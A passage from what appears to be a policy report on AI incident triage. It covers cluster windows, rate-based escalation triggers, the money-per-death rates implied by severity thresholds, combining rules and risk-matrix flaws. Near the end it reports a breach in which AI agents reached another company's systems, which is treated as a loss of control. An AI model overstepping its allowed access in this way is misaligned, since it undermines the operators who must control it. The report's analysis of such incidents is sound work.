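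The last problem is treating a standing condition, meaning continuing harm across a population with no clear start or end, as an event. Once someone finds a continuing harm from a chatbot with users worldwide, the case will keep meeting the cross-border test. Officials must then either leave it permanently escalated and learn nothing new from its status, or stop looking at it and fail to notice if the harm gets worse.

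### Grading clusters together

The proposed remedy for small, repeated harms is to grade them as clusters. The time allowed between incidents depends on the root cause they share:

- about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset
- about 60 days for a shared context, such as similar companion chatbots
- about 90 days for a shared capability, such as different models flattering their users

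These windows are shorter than the six months over which EU banks add up repeated failures, and they can separate related incidents. Suppose three incidents with the same capability cause happen on 1 January, 20 March and 10 July. The first two are 78 days apart and form a cluster, but the third comes 112 days after the second, so the count restarts. In the Russian influence campaign, investigators connected some incidents months or years later, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window.

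A very broad cause creates the opposite problem. Chatbots state falsehoods every day, so a cluster defined as "false statements by chatbots" would keep growing, and its total harm would eventually pass any threshold. Graders would need to define the cause more narrowly and add up the harm over a fixed period.

They would also need data from several companies. A single developer can usually recognise only technical causes, because the other two kinds often involve competitors' products. Even pooled company data would not have revealed the Russian campaign, since three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents.

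### Adjusting for vulnerable victims

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* recommends rating incidents as more severe when they affect children or people with signs of mental illness. Developers already estimate users' ages and flag some mental health risks, so they could pass that information to whoever grades an incident.

The paper doesn't specify how large the adjustment should be, or whether graders should apply it before or after forming a cluster. The order can change the number of escalations. Suppose the adjustment is one level for incidents involving a child. If graders applied it before clustering, a single image that scored Level 3 would reach Level 4 and be escalated internationally, and Grok would have produced thousands of separate escalations. If they first put the images of children into their own cluster and then raised that cluster from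 Level 3 to Level 4, there would be one escalation.

Adjusting grades for a vulnerability also doesn't help rank cases when that vulnerability defines the group. The 0.07% of users in OpenAI's estimate all show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so raising the grade for mental illness would raise every case equally. Adjusting for age would still separate some cases from others.

Graders would need reliable figures on who was affected, and those for Grok vary widely. Gomez and colleagues write that AI Forensics, a research group, found minors in sexual activities in nearly 10% of the content it recovered. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the AI Forensics report they cite, gives a much lower figure for a broader group. About 2% of its 20,000 images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, based on an AI model's age estimates.

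### Escalating when the rate changes

For standing conditions, the researchers propose escalating when harm rises abnormally above an agreed baseline. Banks treat fraud this way because some fraud happens every day and only an unusual loss needs a manager's attention. Trend reporting for medical devices is similar. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, applies the idea to deepfakes and psychological harm.

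Here is how such a trigger might work, with invented numbers throughout. A company's reviewers check a random sample of 200,000 chatbot conversations a week. Over the past half-year they have found an average of 100 harmful replies per sample, with a standard deviation (the typical week-to-week variation) of 12. The chatbot has 40 million conversations a week, so the company estimates 20,000 harmful replies in all. It must escalate if any of these happens:

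- the sample contains more than 136 harmful replies, three standard deviations above the average
- the sample contains more than 112, one standard deviation above, for three weeks running
- the estimated total exceeds 30,000

| Situation | Harmful replies in sample | All conversations | Estimated total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 108 | 40 million | 21,600 | No escalation |
| Sudden fault | 140 | 40 million | 28,000 | Escalate on the one-week limit |
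| Gradual decline | 115, then 118, then 121 | 40 million | 24,200 in the third week | Escalate on the three-week limit |
| Twice as much use | 100 | 80 million | 40,000 | Escalate on the total |

If weekly counts are independent and normally distributed, the two sample limits together would give a false alarm about once every four or five years.

The limit on the total matters because the share of harmful outputs can stay level while the harm multiplies. In Bouchaud's sample of Grok's output from 25 December to 1 January, 53% of images already showed people in minimal clothing, so that share could not have doubled. But the number of images Grok posted rose about fourteenfold between the two nine-day periods. Shares are more useful for checking whether a fix worked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, after X restricted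 the feature, although Grok's own app and website could still produce more explicit images.

Deepfakes also show how the rate on other sites could serve as a baseline. Grok was posting 6,700 undressed images an hour while the other five leading sites for such material averaged 79, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The abuse already existed, and a monitor that compared sites would have detected the increase within a day.

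A baseline can also make serious harm look normal. The invented company would never escalate its usual 20,000 harmful replies a week, so someone has to decide separately whether that number is acceptable. If the rate of harm rose by 0.5% a week and the company kept recalculating its baseline from the latest half-year, the rate would stay only about 7% above the baseline. It would be inside all three limits at first, even though it would grow by 30% in a year. The company would catch this much sooner with a fixed baseline.

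Better detection can also look like an increase in harm. If a new detector found 80% of harmful replies where the old one found 60%, a count of 100 would rise to 133 even if the chatbot hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A company could run both detectors together for a few weeks and adjust the baseline.

Nobody can set such limits across the industry yet, because companies measure different things. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07% of users. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies and regulators to agree on categories, then monitor them continuously, and only then set limits.

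### How much the stress test can support

The researchers chose the ten cases to cover different risks and edge cases, so the five escalations out of ten don't show how often the criteria would escalate ordinary incidents. Two of the cases overlap, because the propaganda aimed at AI training data is part of the Russian influence campaign.

The people who designed the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently and recommend exercises with outside participants. They also had no independent measure of each incident's severity. Their conclusion that the scale graded the Grok and chatbot cases too low was based partly on how severely regulators and the public had treated those cases, and public alarm is an unreliable measure of harm. Even so, the size of the Grok case makes their conclusion plausible.

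The test did not measure false alarms, and criterion 6 could produce many. If the same chatbot error cost one user in France and one in Germany €20 each, the criterion as written would escalate it, because confirmed harm in two countries is enough. Running the criteria on a few hundred randomly chosen incidents from a public database would show how common false alarms are.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of its two most important results. Its summary of the Grok test grades the combined images at Level 3 and escalates them under criterion 6, but other passages say that the severity test caught them or that together they reach Level 4 or 5. The summary grades the chatbot case at Level 4, which should have triggered escalation under criterion 5, but the discussion says that neither case reached Level 4 in any category. Both cases are escalated in every account, so the conflict doesn't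 change the reported outcomes. It does matter to a national triage desk with no cross-border test, which would have to rely on the severity threshold alone to catch such cases. Some passages imply that the threshold would catch them, but the paper also calls it "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm.

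## How much money do the schemes treat as equal to a death?

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Dividing the money by the people gives $20 million per person. This is the law's implied exchange rate, the amount of money per death that results from putting both at the same level. The rate takes effect as soon as an official uses the levels to decide which incident comes first, even though no legislator wrote that a life is worth $20 million and most people who design severity scales would deny having priced anything.

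### How a scale sets a price

In the scale that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of AI experts, the top level, level 5, starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A failure that killed 900,000 people and caused no financial loss would be at level 4, while one that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be at level 5. An official who always dealt with the higher level first would therefore be treating each death as equal to a loss of less than about $111,000.

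If the designers had a fixed price per death in mind, each level's money threshold would equal its death threshold multiplied by that price. But in the survey's scale, levels 3 and 4 both start at about $1 million per death, while level 5 starts at $100,000. The figure drops because level 4 covers a 10,000-fold range of deaths (100 to a million) but only a hundredfold range of losses ($100 million to $10 billion). At the top of level 4, $10 billion is paired with a million deaths, or $10,000 per death.

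Saeri and colleagues did not claim that their anchors were equivalent, and the flaw matters less in a survey of broad risks than it would in incident triage. The level 5 anchor also extends to "over $10 trillion", which would make the rate $10 million per death.

### Where the other rates come from

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety*, a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, grades hazards in military equipment. In the 2012 edition, a hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The edition it replaced, from 2000, set the sum at $1 million. The implied price of a death therefore rose tenfold in 12 years, while American consumer prices rose by about a third. (The military amended the standard again in 2023, so anyone applying it should use that version.)

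New York's rate has also changed. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the bill that New York legislators first passed defined critical harm as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figure of more than 50 people but keeps the $1 billion. This raised the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million per person.

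One of OpenAI's two definitions is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the new laws. It refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Unlike California's definition, it doesn't include serious injuries in those figures, so an incident that paralysed 60 people would not reach them. The wording leaves room for other severe harms, however.

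OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the lowest values that fit this wording, 2,000 people and $200 billion, each person killed or gravely injured is treated as equal to $100 million in damage. Other readings give values from about $22 million (9,000 people and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 people and $900 billion). OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was still applying the framework when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, but the definition may have changed since.

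Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately equated deaths with other harms in their Harm Severity Levels, which is unusual. They chose six death tolls and then set amounts of other harms that they considered equally bad. At level 1, one death is equivalent to $10 million in damage or 300 people out of work for at least a year.

| Scheme | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
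| SB 53 | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Over 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| MIL-STD-882E, top level | One killed or totally disabled | $10 million | $10 million |
| Harm Severity Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1; 20; 700; 3.5 million killed | $10 million; $200 million; $7 billion; $35 trillion | $10 million |
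| Harm Severity Level 4 | 40,000 killed | $40 billion | $1 million |
| Harm Severity Level 6 | 500 million killed | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| EU rules for cloud and other digital companies | One killed | €500,000, or less for small companies | €500,000 or less |
| Expert survey, level 5 | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

In the money column, SB 53 counts only property damage, while the Preparedness Framework counts any economic damage, including lost wages and sales. The same disaster would usually produce a larger figure under the Preparedness Framework, so the gap between the two schemes' rates is somewhat smaller in practice than it looks.

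The $40 billion at Harm Severity Level 4 should probably be $400 billion. The same level lists 12 million people out of work, which keeps the ratio of 300 jobs per death, so only the money figure is inconsistent. The table appears to contain at least one other error, since level 5 requires only 15,000 people out of work, far fewer than level 4.

An assessor who used the printed figure would rate a $50 billion loss at level 4 and an accident that killed 30,000 people at level 3. At the researchers' usual rate, those deaths equal a $300 billion loss, so the assessor would have ranked the two events in the wrong order by the scale's own standard.

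The two columns can't match at level 6 because there isn't enough money in the world. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would equal $5 quadrillion, roughly ten times all the world's private wealth.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments assign a monetary value to preventing a death when they decide whether a safer road or a new regulation is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation updates its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) each year, and the latest figure, in force since March 2026, is $14.2 million.

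The value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to cut their risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The evidence comes largely from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The figure does not measure a person's earnings, or what anyone would pay to escape certain death. It suits an AI failure that slightly raises the risk for a million strangers better than one that leaves a particular patient on a faulty ventilator, because most people would spend far more than $14.2 million to save someone they could name.

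The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values injuries as fractions of a death. Researchers rated how much each type of injury reduces the quality and length of a person's life, then grouped the ratings into six levels. These are the fractions with their values at the latest figure:

| Injury level | Fraction of a death | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
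| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

A triage desk could use these fractions to correct a fault in several of the scales in earlier sections, which give a paralysed passenger little or no more weight than a bruised one. Ten critical injuries would count as nearly six deaths, and ten minor ones as 0.03 of a death.

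SB 53 gives serious injuries the same weight as deaths. Fifty of either would put a risk at the edge of the law's threshold, as would $1 billion in damage. The department values 50 deaths at $710 million and 50 "serious" injuries at about $75 million, though the comparison is loose because the law does not use the department's injury levels. By the department's values, the law gives both deaths and injuries more weight than property damage, and it gives injuries far more weight than the department would.

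Most of the American rates in the table are close to the department's figure. The $20 million in SB 53 is about 1.4 times that figure, and the $10 million in MIL-STD-882E is about 0.7 times. The expert survey's $100,000 is less than a hundredth of it. The choice between rates that far apart matters, because a desk that used the survey's scale would rank financial losses above deaths in cases where almost any government economist would do the reverse.

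Rates also go out of date. The department's figure was $9.1 million in 2012, slightly below the $10 million in that year's MIL-STD-882E. It has since grown by about 3.5% a year because prices and incomes have risen, while the standard's figure is fixed. If that growth continues, the department's figure will pass SB 53's $20 million in the mid-2030s.

Official values are also open to dispute. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its guidance on these values less than two years after publishing it, citing weak evidence and the appearance of "improperly inflating benefits" to support the regulations it wanted.

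### Is a threshold a valuation?

Designers can fairly reply that a threshold only marks where an incident becomes important enough to act on. New York's amendment, for example, brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That is a more likely reason for the change from 100 people to 50 than a new view of what a life is worth. OpenAI likewise says it set its figures deliberately high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

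This defence works for a law that only separates incidents a company must report from those it need not. Officials can receive one report about 60 deaths and another about $2 billion in damage without ranking them. The defence fails when somebody uses the same threshold to decide which incidents to handle first, as users of a five-level scale almost inevitably will.

### Whose money, and what it might have bought

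A dollar also matters more to some people than to others. If an AI payroll fault took $1,000 from each of a million poor households, the total loss would be $1 billion. A scale based on total losses would rank this equal to the destruction of an insured company's $1 billion data centre, even though the households would be much worse off than the company.

Some schemes adjust for this by measuring a loss against the victim's resources, so the amount they treat as equal to a death depends on who lost the money. The EU rules for digital companies do this for small firms, and the airline matrix does it for every airline by equating multiple deaths with a loss of 30% of the annual budget. For two deaths, that is $1.5 million per death at an airline with a $10 million budget and $1.5 billion per death at one with a $10 billion budget. A desk that adjusts for resources would do better to adjust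 the losses of households and keep the weight of a death fixed.

Large financial losses can also cause deaths, because people who lose their income may skip medicine or heating, and a government with less revenue may cut health care. As a made-up example, if every $100 million of lost income led to one extra death, a $2 billion loss would eventually kill 20 people. Someone who believed that losses cause deaths in this way could defend treating a smaller sum as equal to a death, since some of the harm counted as money would be deaths.

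The number of deaths caused by a given financial loss varies widely. A billion dollars stolen from one investment fund would lead to a very different number of deaths than a billion dollars of missed welfare payments. It seems better to estimate the indirect deaths in each case and count them as deaths, which also avoids counting them twice, once as lives and again as money.

### Refusing to compare

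Some people object to any common scale for deaths and money. They argue that a person, unlike a sum of money, can't be replaced. They also fear that a company with a published price per death will treat deaths as one more business cost. In the strictest version of this view, any death outranks any financial loss.

The strict rule is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are in triage. Almost every large outage has some small chance of killing someone, so if any chance is enough, nearly every incident goes to the top of the queue. If officials instead ignore chances below one in 100, they will put a certain $1 billion loss ahead of a one-in-200 chance of a death. They will then be acting as if a death mattered less than a $200 billion loss, which is still an exchange rate between deaths and money, though a very high one.

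A more moderate position is to record deaths and money separately and never convert one into the other. Medical device regulators can do this because they aren't responsible for financial losses. An official who receives reports about both hospitals and factories but has only one team to send can't, because choosing where to send the team means weighing deaths against money.

If the scheme gives no guidance, whoever is on duty has to decide how much money equals a death. Suppose the team can prevent either ten deaths at one site or a $120 million loss at another. A night officer who values a death at $5 million would prevent the loss, and a day officer who values it at $50 million would prevent the deaths. If the scheme set the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, the ten deaths would count for $142 million, and both officers would prevent them.

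The officer on duty may still know something that justifies a different choice, such as that the ten people are already being evacuated. If the rate is written down, the officer can use it as a default and record the reason for departing from it. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published figure, such as the missing zero in the table of harm levels, which they couldn't do if the officer had only a mental estimate.

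## How does the rule for combining harms change the ranking?

An official who has a fixed rate of money per death can add deaths and losses together. Most schemes have no such rate and combine them by some other rule. Two officials who agree on every score can still rank the incidents in opposite orders if they use different rules.

Suppose a scheme scores bodily harm, financial loss and loss of privacy from 0 to 100 and weights them equally. An AI system that calculates drug doses makes an error that kills a patient but does no other harm, so the incident scores 100, 0 and 0. Another AI system that schedules home carers fails and causes some injuries, a moderate financial loss and a modest data leak, so that incident scores 40, 40 and 40. In the formulas, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the three scores, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are their weights, which add up to 1.

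| Rule | Formula | Dosing error (100, 0, 0) | Scheduling failure (40, 40, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ | 33 | 40 |
| Maximum | the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ | 100 | 40 |
| Gate | escalate if *s*₁ is at least 90 | Escalate | Don't escalate |
| Count | how many scores are at least 30 | 1 | 3 |

The average and the count rank the scheduling failure first, while the maximum and the gate rank the death first. All four rules are in use. The US cyber scoring system takes a weighted average, INES takes the maximum, the 2026 escalation criteria include a gate, and the EU's rules for banks mostly count thresholds.

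### What each rule hides

Averaging in the two zeros lowers the score for the patient's death. A designer could fix this example by giving bodily harm more than 40% of the weight, but other incidents would still be ranked wrongly. If bodily harm has half the weight and the other two harms a quarter each, the death scores 50, while an incident with slight injuries and very large losses of money and privacy (10, 100, 100) scores 55. Adding categories also lowers a death's score. On a form with ten equally weighted harms, the dosing error would score only 10.

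Taking the maximum keeps low scores from diluting a death, but it ignores every harm except the worst. The dosing error would still score 100 if it had also bankrupted the hospital and exposed every patient's records. The scheduling failure did three kinds of harm, yet it scores 40, the same as an incident that did only one of them.

Which incidents a gate escalates depends on where its line is set. With the line at 90, an error that paralyses a patient and scores 85 doesn't escalate. At 40, both incidents in the table escalate, so the gate no longer helps to choose between them.

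A count ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 30, an incident that scores 31 on all three harms counts 3 and outranks the death, which counts 1. If the threshold rises to 50, the death still counts 1 but the scheduling failure counts 0, which reverses their order. A count can also include the same problem several times. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) warns that closely correlated factors add little information. A longer bank outage usually affects more clients and costs more, so one fault can easily pass the thresholds for duration, clients and cost.

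### Why averaging levels is unsound

The example assumed that a score of 40 was two-fifths as bad as a score of 100. Most severity scales only put levels in order, and as Krisper explains, their numbers are labels that can't be meaningfully added or multiplied.

Anyone can test this by changing the labels. Krisper lists several common ways to number five levels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the levels in the same order, but they give different averages:

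| Incident | Levels | Average with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing error | highest, lowest, lowest | 2.3 | 6 |
| Scheduling failure | middle, middle, middle | 3 | 4 |

The facts are the same in both columns, and so is each harm's level. Whoever chose the labels decided which incident came first.

Adding levels can make sense when each level represents a fixed multiple of the one below. The levels then work like logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying quantities. This works for severity and probability, which people multiply to get risk. It doesn't work for two kinds of harm, such as deaths and losses, because it would multiply deaths by dollars. Aviation avoids this problem by giving each cell of its grid a numerical value before adding.

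The other three rules need less from the scale. For a gate or a count, a grader only needs to know whether a harm has reached a certain level. The maximum also requires each level to be equally severe for every type of harm, and few AI severity scales have been shown to meet this requirement.

### Two attempts to use order alone

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to rank kinds of AI harm without assigning numbers to severity. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. The annotations recorded who was harmed but not how badly, so they ranked nine groups of people instead, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. For each kind of harm, they plotted the groups' ranks against the cumulative share of annotations and used the area under the curve as the harm's score.

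With nine groups, the area works out as:

score = (average rank − ½) ÷ 9

The method therefore still averages ranks and treats them as equally spaced. A harm that falls half on the lowest group and half on the highest scores 0.5, the same as a harm that falls entirely on the middle group.

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial harm scored lowest at 0.51. The order of the groups explains much of this, because political harms tend to fall on the general public. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and let users replace it. When they swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed. But the orders that gave the lowest and highest possible scores moved physical harm from 0.13 to 0.86. A triage desk could not use the published order anyway, because it would count a worker's death for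 less than a nuisance to the general public.

Giudici and colleagues applied the same score to the MIT tracker's severity levels, then combined its direct, indirect and inferred ratings in a shape called a Lorenz zonoid. For each category of harm, they counted the incidents at each of the five levels under each kind of rating. For every possible combination of levels, they plotted its share of the five levels against its share of the incidents under each kind of rating. The zonoid encloses all these points and is larger when the incidents are spread less evenly across the levels.

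The zonoid doesn't treat the level labels as numbers, but it also discards their order, so its shape would stay the same if every incident in a category moved from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An index based on the zonoid's volume ranks the ten harms in exactly the reverse order of the AI Harmonics score for direct harm. Environmental harm, where almost every grade is "negligible", comes first on the index and last on the score.

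Both methods rank categories of harm, so neither would tell an official which of two incidents to handle first.

### How a risk matrix reverses two risks

Risk matrices like HSE's, which combine severity with probability, can also put incidents in the wrong order. The risk analyst Tony Cox published an influential critique of them in 2008, and Krisper retells one of his examples, which uses an older edition of the US military's safety standard. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. The matrix classes both leaks as frequent, but it treats a one-ounce spill as negligible and a 10-pound spill as more severe, so it rates the first leak "medium" and the second "high". Over a week, however, the first tank loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

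Better cell boundaries can't remove every such reversal. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal risk, defined as probability times impact, lie on a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight. In a matrix that divides both scales at 0.5, a risk with a probability and an impact of 0.49 is "low" and one with a probability of 0.05 and an impact of 0.6 is "medium", even though the first risk is larger (0.24 versus 0.03).

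Cox therefore proposed a weaker condition, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. He added that a small change in a risk should not move it straight from green to red, and that equal risks should share a colour as far as possible. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. In it, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

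The bottom row of the matrix is awkward for AI triage because it rates unlikely events green, however bad they would be. The row has to be green because it includes probabilities close to zero. A designer could set a minimum probability for the row, or use a gate for the few outcomes that officials must hear about even when unlikely.

### Worse than a coin toss

The most serious fault appears when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. The matrix has two rows and two columns. A hazard is "high" if both its values are high, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. With a constant of 0.75 and a dividing line at 0.5, four hazards might look like this:

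| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

Under these assumptions, every "medium" hazard has a risk below 0.125 and every "low" hazard has a risk above it. An official who used the matrix to choose between a medium hazard and a low one would be wrong every time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

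Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because people have worked hardest to prevent the most serious hazards. They checked for the problem in a matrix of 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. They found reversals only after adding four invented data points based on the trend in the real ones.

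The benchmark also depended on a judgement about severity. It treated HIV as 1,000 times as severe as the Epstein–Barr virus, which is usually mild but was far more common in donors. The risk from Epstein–Barr then came out 900 times as great as the risk from HIV. Treating HIV as a million times as severe would have put it slightly ahead. Someone has to decide how much worse one outcome is than the other before a calculation can show that a matrix has ranked two risks wrongly.

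### Rankings that depend on the numbering

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 oil industry papers that recommended risk matrices, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014). A higher number meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers and a lesser risk in the other five. That choice can change which risk ranks first.

When probability and consequence are each scored from 1 to 5 and then multiplied, the ranking can depend on which end of the scale is worst. If 5 is worst, a rare catastrophe scores 1 for probability and 5 for consequence, which multiply to 5. A middling risk scores 3 on both, which multiply to 9, so it ranks first. If 1 is worst, the catastrophe scores 5 for probability and 1 for consequence, and the middling risk still scores 3 on both. The products are still 5 and 9, but lower numbers are now worse,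 so the catastrophe ranks first.

The three researchers also found that small changes to the width of the categories could reorder the risks. In one typical matrix, the top category began at $20 million, so a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss got the same score. The researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering, concludes that the faults are inherent in the structure of a matrix and recommends formal decision analysis instead.

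### The case for keeping matrices

A triage officer with an hour to respond can't carry out a formal decision analysis but can quickly fill in a matrix. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends matrices to companies building very advanced AI, partly because people can use them to compare different kinds of risk. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox himself thought matrices could be very useful when severity and probability rise together. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

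The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows one matrix to cover injuries, pollution and financial loss if its users can express them all in common terms, such as money. Such a matrix therefore needs a way to convert between different kinds of harm, just as an average does.

Designers can also remove some of the faults, as Taggart and Wilke (2025) did for weather warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. They describe a rule that requires a 10% chance in any one category before forecasters issue a warning. Under this rule, a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather produces no warning. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse does produce one, although the first forecast is plainly more threatening.

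Their solution is to make the categories overlap. The threatening forecast then has a 27% chance of weather that is "moderate or worse", 18% for "severe or worse" and 9% for "extreme". The forecaster marks one cell for each category above the mildest and uses the highest warning level among the marked cells. Under this maximum rule, an increase in a hazard's likelihood or severity can never lower the warning level. An AI triage form could do the same by asking for the chance of at least one death, at least 10 and at least 100.

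Clearer labels help too. In two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that people understood matrices better when the labels rose as steeply as the risks, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Matrices did not always work better than plain text. With an ordinary matrix, members of the public got only seven of 18 comparisons right, according to the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research.

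### Four cases under four rules

The scores below are illustrative, and no agency has issued them. They cover health, money, and rights and privacy. For money, a loss of £5 billion scores 100, and each tenfold reduction in the loss lowers the score by about 25 points.

- **Synnovis** scores 80 for health because the attack contributed to a death, 70 for money, and 20 for rights because intruders reached a medical laboratory's systems.
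- **The Grok images** score 20 for likely distress, 10 for money, and 90 for rights because of the scale of the abuse.
- **Jaguar Land Rover** scores 0 for health, 90 for its £1.9 billion loss, and 10 for the intrusion.
- **The Hugging Face breach** scores 0 for health, 10 for the cost of cleaning up, and 30 for the agents' access to another company's systems.

A case passes the gate if it involves a death or a developer's loss of control over an AI system. Cases that pass rank above those that don't, and the average sets the order within each group.

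| Case | Scores (health, money, rights) | Average | Maximum | Gate | Count of scores of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis | 80, 70, 20 | 57 (1st) | 80 (3rd) | Open (1st) | 2 (1st) |
| Grok images | 20, 10, 90 | 40 (2nd) | 90 (joint 1st) | Closed (3rd) | 1 (joint 2nd) |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0, 90, 10 | 33 (3rd) | 90 (joint 1st) | Closed (4th) | 1 (joint 2nd) |
| Hugging Face breach | 0, 10, 30 | 13 (4th) | 30 (4th) | Open (2nd) | 0 (4th) |

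Synnovis ranks first under three of the rules. It keeps its lead in the average unless money gets more than about 69% of the weight or rights more than about 46%, with the other two harms sharing the rest equally. Under the maximum it ranks third, but it would rank first if the grader scored every death at 100, even one with several causes.

Synnovis's lead over Jaguar Land Rover is less secure than the table suggests, because the scores value a death far more highly than governments do. At the US Department of Transportation's values, the death counts for $14.2 million. If all 170 harmed patients had "serious" injuries, they would add about $255 million. Adding the highest estimate of the attack's financial cost, about $1.3 billion, brings the total to just under $1.6 billion, compared with about $2.5 billion for Jaguar Land Rover. An official who simply added up the harms would therefore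 put the carmaker first. The stronger reason to send a team to Synnovis is the harm that a quick response could still prevent, which none of the four rules takes into account.

The order of Grok and Jaguar Land Rover could easily change. They tie under two rules, and Jaguar Land Rover's score depends on how the scale converts large losses into points. If the money score rose in direct proportion to the loss, a £1.9 billion loss would score 38 instead of 90, and Jaguar Land Rover would drop to third under the maximum rule.

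The Hugging Face breach ranks second or last, depending on whether the rule includes a gate. Grok scores at least as high on all three harms, so no choice of weights or thresholds could put the breach above it. Yet OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. If officials think such an escape deserves urgent attention because the next one could reach a hospital, they would need a gate for it or a separate score for potential severity.

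## Do different graders give the same incident the same grade?

Every combining rule starts from scores that people assign. Two people often score the same incident differently, and one person may score it differently on another day. Researchers test whether graders agree by giving several of them the same cases, and whether a grader is consistent by giving that person the same cases again months later.

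### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two officials each sort the same 100 incidents into urgent and not urgent:

| | Second official: urgent | Second official: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| First official: urgent | 4 | 6 |
| First official: not urgent | 6 | 84 |

The two graders agree on 88 incidents, but they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Each calls only 10% of incidents urgent, so if they had picked at random at that rate, both would have said "urgent" 1% of the time and "not urgent" 81% of the time.

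Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

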